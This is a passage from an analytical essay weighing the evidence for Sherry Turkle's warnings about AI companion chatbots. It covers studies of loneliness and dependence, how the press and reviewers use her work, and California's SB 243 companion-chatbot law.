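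Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a study from China in which severely lonely college students talked to Replika and were less lonely after one, three and five months. How much this counts against Turkle's warnings depends on how the researchers chose the comparison students, who did not use Replika. If the finding holds up, months of use do not make every lonely person lonelier, and a policy that assumes they do would deprive some people of help.

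### Emotional dependence

Estimates of how many people become dependent on chatbots vary with the definition. The MIT and OpenAI trial scored emotional dependence from participants' answers to questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependence in what people typed. They define overreliance as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. Signs include trouble ending a conversation, leaving important judgments to the chatbot and putting it before other people.

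The researchers examined 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, after excluding purely fictional role-play. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm, such as a damaged relationship or growing isolation, appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

The first figure is the one most likely to be quoted, and it requires careful interpretation because a long conversation is more likely to contain at least one worrying remark. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such remarks do not establish harm. The records also rarely show dependence developing. Among participants whose records had usable dates, about half had chat histories that covered only a few hours. The harm figure could also be too low, because a user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot.

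Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. The posts describe comfort, practice for difficult conversations and a place to explore identity, as well as attachment that crowded out friends and schoolwork. The researchers selected posts partly by searching for words that suggest attachment, distress and overuse, so the collection can illustrate dependence but can't show how common it is. They also use Turkle's phrase "artificial intimacy" when reviewing other people's work, though they may not have taken it from her.

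The most relevant finding from these posts is that users felt guilt, obligation, grief or distress even when they knew the companion was artificial. Children kept treating the robot Cog as a playmate after Scassellati showed them how it worked, and the posts suggest that older users respond similarly to much better machines. This weakens the case for relying on reminders that a chatbot is not a person.

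Shutdowns offer another way to study users' dependence on companion chatbots. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Because a company can withdraw a companion overnight, users who most trusted that a machine would never leave them have the most to lose.

Distress of this kind is real, but nobody yet knows how much of it companion chatbots cause. According to a 2026 research review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, studies have documented dependency and displacement in some groups of users but have not yet measured how much chatbots cause them across the population.

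### Do people come to expect less of one another?

A loneliness questionnaire is a poor test of Turkle's main concern, that people come to expect less from each other. Loneliness is the gap between the company people have and the company they want. If chatbots led a man to expect less from his friends, he might therefore score as less lonely, and researchers would record an improvement.

The Replika trial partly tests Turkle's warnings. Participants rated how they felt about the things they do with others, as a measure of social health, and three weeks of chatting produced no significant change. If chatbots quickly made people enjoy human company less, these ratings should have shown some sign of it. But the participants were adults with long experience of other people, and Turkle worries most about children who have little such experience.

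Some experimental support comes from research on robots. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2023 study by Kim and McGill in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers. Apparently, seeing a machine as more human can lead people to see others as less human. This comes close to Turkle's fear, though a shift in attitude after a single video may not last.

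Habits formed with machines also reportedly carry over to people. In research that Guingrich and Graziano summarize, a parent said their son shouted when ignored because Google's voice assistant responded to that tone and he thought his parent would too. But several of the Replika users they studied said the app had made them better communicators. One, a woman recovering from sexual trauma, valued the chatbot because it put no pressure on her and did not keep track of who owed what. She said she still had very good human friends and that the chatbot had helped her feel safe, though Turkle might take her reasons for valuing it as a sign that she was losing patience with the demands of human relationships.

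### The 70% figure

Publicity for Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy* says that over 70% of teens "rely on AI for companionship and emotional support". The likely source is a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of media. The survey found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, but only about a third used one for social interaction or relationships.

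The publicity has thus treated having ever tried a companion as relying on one. The 72% includes any teenager who once spent ten minutes joking with a cartoon character, but it would be odd to say she relies on it for emotional support. Even the third who used companions socially may not depend on them, since the category covers any social use.

Nguyen and colleagues cite even lower figures from recent American surveys, in which 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Among adults, 10% use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. These surveys asked about chatbots in general, so they are not directly comparable with a survey about companions, but all the figures are far below 70%.

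Even 12% of American teenagers is more than two million people. The surveys suggest that most teenagers have tried a companion, while a minority confide in a chatbot. The exaggeration matters because, if most teenagers already relied on AI for emotional support, Turkle's "robotic moment" would have arrived for most of a generation.

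## Where do journalists and lawmakers draw on her work?

Journalists often turn to Turkle when they write about people who treat chatbots as friends or lovers. Her influence on lawmakers is harder to trace. In 2025 California passed one of the first American laws on companion chatbots, and two long committee analyses of the bill discuss loneliness and emotional attachment to machines but don't mention her.

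Journalists and lawmakers may be connected to Turkle's work in four ways that are easily confused. They may name her, use her terms with or without credit, or include her as an interviewee, panelist or author. They may also reach a similar view with no demonstrated debt to her. An interview shows that a journalist wanted her opinion, but a similar view is weak evidence of her influence, because many people have worried that machines might replace friends.

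### What the press uses her for

Forbes named Turkle and used one of her terms in a March 2026 article about women with "AI boyfriends." She described the phenomenon as "artificial intimacy," according to MIT SHASS's *More women are dating AI boyfriends. What that says about modern dating* (2026), a notice from her school at MIT. The term makes it clear that a boyfriend who listens, remembers everything and never "ghosts" anyone is a product. But it also passes judgment on the relationship. A woman who is happy with her AI boyfriend would probably not call the relationship artificial, so using the term puts her side of the argument at a disadvantage from the start.

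NPR put the same term in the title of a TED Radio Hour episode with Turkle as the main guest, *How our relationships are changing in the age of "artificial intimacy"*. An earlier NPR conversation with her was titled "If a bot relationship FEELS real, should we care that it's not?" On February 27, 2026, she took part in a PBS discussion with Justin Gregg and Nick Thompson. According to her notice of the program, *Can AI companionship cure loneliness* (2026), the question was whether AI is a cure for loneliness or a symptom of something gone very wrong. It could be both, since AI companionship could ease loneliness even if rising demand for it points to a problem.

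Holcombe interviewed Turkle as an expert for the CNN article *Tech bros say AI may become your friend*, which responds to a suggestion by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that AI could help fix loneliness. According to MIT News, Turkle said that "there is no intimacy without vulnerability" and that AI offers connection without it. She called the result a quick fix that is "not sustaining".

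Her first point depends on how she defines intimacy. If intimacy requires vulnerability, and people risk nothing with a chatbot, then they have no intimacy with it, whatever they feel. But the users who grieved when the companion app Soulmate closed had plainly been vulnerable, so Turkle needs the narrower claim that they were not vulnerable to another person. Her second point, that the comfort does not last, is a factual claim, and the trials so far have been too short to settle it. Readers of a news story may not notice when an expert moves from a definition to a factual claim.

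*Are AI chatbots making us less human?* (Kane, DelViscio and colleagues), a Scientific American podcast from September 2026, uses Turkle's older research to introduce her new book. The host, Rachel Feltman, recalls dropping her Tamagotchi into a glass of milk as a small child and watching it slowly fail. Feltman says Turkle's work makes it unsurprising that she remembers this so vividly. Turkle then describes in an interview how people went from talking to each other through machines to talking to the machines. The Tamagotchi story is evidence of attachment but not of harm, and a listener could reasonably conclude that children get over such things.

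The magazine also named her in an article on whether people should be polite to AI. According to MIT News, she thinks they should, because people who get used to being rude to machines may carry the habit into their relationships. This is compatible with her view that nobody should treat a program as a person, because she is concerned with the user's character, not the machine's feelings.

Publications with little else in common draw on her work. Turkle took part in a podcast for Truthout, a left-wing news site, and *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026) introduces it with the remark "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver." The remark presents her claim about falling expectations as fact, though the evidence for it is still indirect.

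*The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*, an article in the religious conservative magazine First Things, quotes Turkle's line from The Atlantic that AI doesn't care what users do after a conversation. It adds that "Turkle was right" and then gives evidence that companies have treated user safety as an afterthought. But whether a machine cares about users is a separate question from whether its company protects them. A company can program a machine that cares about nothing to send a suicidal user to a crisis line, and a company's negligence is not evidence of whether its machine cares.

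Freethink's *Relationships 5.0* credits Turkle with the phrase "alone together" when describing researchers' fear that people with machine partners will lose touch with other humans. It also notes that there is surprisingly little research on the effects of such partners.

### The reception of *Artificial Intimacy*

Reviewers have mostly praised the 2026 book. Jennifer Szalai, in The New York Times, described it as a book about "the acceleration of human attempts to seek connection with chatbots", according to MIT News' *Why Confiding Your Woes to a Robot Isn’t Going to Help*, a summary named after her review. Szalai observes that people have let chatbots into some of the most private parts of their emotional lives. In an extract from the newspaper on Turkle's website, the reviewer calls Turkle an elegant writer and says her closing warning, that AI has encouraged a descent into "passivity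 and post-truth", "rings terribly true", though this is an opinion and not a test of the claim.

In The New Republic, So makes the largest claim for her influence. He sets her beside Marshall McLuhan, who studied how media reshape perception, and Neil Postman, who wrote about television and public life. He writes that much of today's debate about social media and AI "still takes place within the territory she first mapped". His evidence is that Turkle saw unusually early that computers would affect people's inner lives. This supports the claim that she came first, but to show that later writers drew on her work, he would also need to show that they had read her.

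The science writer James Gleick reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books together with a history of ELIZA. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* begins with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who spent hours talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and came to think of it as a friend. When Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, the chatbot answered that it did not know whether it had an inner life, but that the conversation had felt engaging. Dawkins later told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Gleick regards this belief as the kind of delusion ELIZA produced sixty years ago.

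Gleick's page displays Turkle's line about the "original sin" of a program saying "I", and the Dawkins story illustrates it well. The chatbot gave its disclaimer in the first person, and Dawkins, who knows the philosophical literature on consciousness, was more impressed by the speaker than by the doubt it expressed. Cooperman quotes the same line, crediting Turkle by name, to explain why she wants to slap every chatbot that says "I", or rather the people who allow it.

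Other praise comes from review extracts that Turkle and her publishers selected, so it cannot show how critics as a whole received the book. Bookends, the book's British publisher, quotes Becky Hogge of the Financial Times on its "often haunting vignettes" and The Spectator's "A call to arms". Her American publisher says several newspapers named it among the best books of 2026. The extract closest to a reservation comes from Andrew McDiarmid in the Los Angeles Review of Books. He notes Turkle's admission that sometimes the only advantage of the real is that it is real, though a lonely person deciding whether to close the app might want a better reason.

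*Friendship Does Not Compute*, a review of *Alone Together* in The New Atlantis, makes a more searching criticism of Turkle's earlier work. It reads the book as a story of lost innocence, in which a hopeful early age of computing gives way to something worse, and asks whether it was really the world that had changed. Turkle worries about people projecting their own perceptions onto machines, and the review finds it curious that she does not ask whether her own perceptions had colored that early age. The question still applies, because phrases such as "original sin" keep the story of a fall, while her own account of ELIZA's users in the 1960s suggests that people were confiding in machines well before any such fall.

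### Turkle's own part in policy debates

Turkle has contributed directly to policy discussion, mainly by questioning its starting point. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, several experts consider what unintended consequences AI care may have for human relationships. In her signed response, Turkle objects that the question assumes chatbots will act as therapists and asks only how to constrain them. She wants to ask instead whether AI is an appropriate therapist at all.

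Turkle's colleagues tell her that there are "no people for these jobs". She replies that the money now going into AI therapy could train "an army of mental health professionals" and rebuild community spaces. This argument works well against a public health service that buys chatbots instead of hiring staff, but less well against private investors, who would not necessarily spend their money on therapists if they could not invest in chatbots.

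She also rejects the usual measure of success, a drop in loneliness after a chat. She argues that a human therapist may be trying to build a patient's inner capacity for relationships, empathy and resilience, rather than to send the patient home happier that day.

Turkle proposes three principles for AI in people's intimate lives. First, children should not use AI that pretends to be in a relationship with them, because they are still learning what a relationship is. An adult can compare an AI's "I'll always be on your side" with a friend who stocked the refrigerator after a death, but a child has little to compare it with. Second, people should ask of every product whether it enhances inner life or inhibits growth. She applies this test to "grieftech", avatars of the dead, which may help people mourn or let them refuse to say goodbye. Third, companies should not make products that pretend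 to be people.

Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy chatbot company Woebot, disagrees with Turkle in the same publication. Darcy expects few unintended consequences from chatbots built for mental health care, provided that regulators evaluate them properly. Researchers often judge such chatbots by the "working alliance", which covers agreement on tasks and goals and the bond between patient and therapist. One questionnaire item asks whether users feel that the chatbot cares about them even when they do things it may not approve of. Darcy values a high score because people who feel understood are more willing to do the hard work of therapy. Turkle would take the same score as a sign that patients wrongly believe the chatbot cares about them. A trial could show whether patients recover, but not whether it is acceptable for their recovery to depend on that mistaken belief.

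Turkle and Darcy agree more about companion apps. Darcy says the relationship is the product in these apps, and that companies may encourage dependency to profit from it. She also points to a gap in regulation. Loneliness is not a diagnosable disorder, so the Food and Drug Administration has no authority over an app that promises to cure it, while the maker of a clinical tool faces an expensive approval process.

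Another contributor, Robert Levenson, treats empathy as a technical problem that AI has not yet solved. He describes a therapy bot that asked what was worrying him, replied "Gosh" to his answer and then fell silent. A better bot would answer his objection but not Turkle's, because its empathy would still be simulated.

Turkle was less concerned with what companies or governments should do in her essay for After Babel, a site associated with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In his introduction, Haidt calls her the Neil Postman of the present day. Turkle urges readers to see themselves "not as victims but as empowered consumers", to eat with their families and to keep phones out of the bedroom and the car, but she proposes no law. She also describes how little her warnings can achieve by themselves. At a college reunion in 2024, she demonstrated ChatGPT's new voice and then explained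 why a chatbot cannot know or hear anyone. Over the following days, her classmates asked her to help them install the program on their phones instead of discussing her concerns.

After Babel later appealed to parents in *Don’t Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, which lists her essay first among five. The call for legal action and government regulation comes from another contributor, Gaia Bernstein. Two more of the five pieces use "artificial intimacy", one in its title. The extracts that After Babel reprints do not credit Turkle with the phrase, so they are evidence that her term is in circulation but not that the writers got it from her.

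### California's SB 243

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 after a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of intimate conversation with a chatbot. The bill's early versions would have required companies to remind all users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that a companion chatbot was not human. Companies would also have needed outside audits and a protocol for users who expressed suicidal thoughts. They would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or pressing people to use them more.

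The California Senate Judiciary Committee does not name Turkle in *Companion chatbots* (2025), its analysis for a hearing that April. It relies instead on a long quotation from Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, who warned in MIT Technology Review of "addictive intelligence". They argue that people who want an AI to care about them use language that draws caring replies from it, and that repeated exposure to such flattery may weaken their ability to deal with people who have desires of their own. Common Sense Media makes a related point in its letter of support, that companions do not expose young people to conflict and differing views. Both passages resemble Turkle's argument about friction, but neither shows any sign of drawing on her work.

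Turkle and Pataranutaporn wrote together about the Setzer case in *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, where they called a chatbot's emotion "a performance of emotion". The essay that the committee quotes came out in August 2024, two months before the lawsuit that brought the case to public attention, so their joint article must be later. The article shows that Turkle worked with someone whose words reached legislators, but it does not show that her own words did.

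The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), prepared for a July 8 hearing, does not name her either. The omission is more striking here because the committee's account of chatbots begins with Weizenbaum and ELIZA, where a reference to Turkle would have been natural. In Oregon, the phrase "attachment capture" in testimony on another chatbot bill, SB 1546, does not show borrowing from Turkle. It resembles her warning that AI is coming for "our capacity for attachment", but attachment is a basic term in developmental psychology.

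The Assembly committee comes closest to Turkle when it answers the bill's opponents. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies argued that the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad. They asked whether a program that conducts mock job interviews would be meeting a user's "social needs". They also argued that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT didn't need regular reminders because users were unlikely to mistake them for humans. They added that a 2018 California law already required bots to disclose that they were bots. This overstates that law, which covers only bots used to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

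The committee replied that a mock interview is not a core social relationship, but that people do form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots. It cited a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. The committee wrote that the bill was about not only deception but also "the emotional entanglement that can lead to real-world harm". Turkle has long held a similar view, since the people she worries about often know they are talking to a machine.

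If that is right, however, a reminder is an odd remedy, because it corrects a false belief that the committee had just explained was not the main problem. Turkle makes this objection in her response for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. She writes that a chatbot may carry a notice that its characters are not real people, while everything else about the experience implies "I am a person". TechNet and Turkle could thus agree that reminders accomplish little, TechNet because users are not fooled and Turkle because users respond to the machine anyway.

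The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 is weaker on this point than the July bill. A company must tell users that a companion chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must always tell users it knows are minors, and by default must remind them at least every three hours and suggest a break. Legislators dropped the outside audits and the provision on unpredictable rewards. The Assembly committee had read that provision as covering unprompted messages such as "I miss you", so the provision might have limited some of the pretend empathy Turkle objects to.

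The law does not restrict chatbots' use of the word "I". A chatbot can tell a 13-year-old that it loves her and will always be there, as long as a notice appears every three hours. Companies must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, whereas Turkle thinks children should not have them at all. Another California bill, AB 1064, was closer to her position. Its spring 2025 version would have prohibited companion chatbots likely to create an ongoing emotional attachment in a child. Newsom vetoed a later version.

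Even a legislature that agreed with Turkle would find it hard to enact her rule against chatbots using the first person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that SB 243's limits on rewards and its suicide protocol regulated speech by its content. Under the First Amendment, courts uphold such rules only if they serve a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. A first-person ban would probably face the same challenge. Courts are more lenient when the state requires a business to disclose a fact about its product, so lawmakers have a reason to require notices even if they doubt that notices work.
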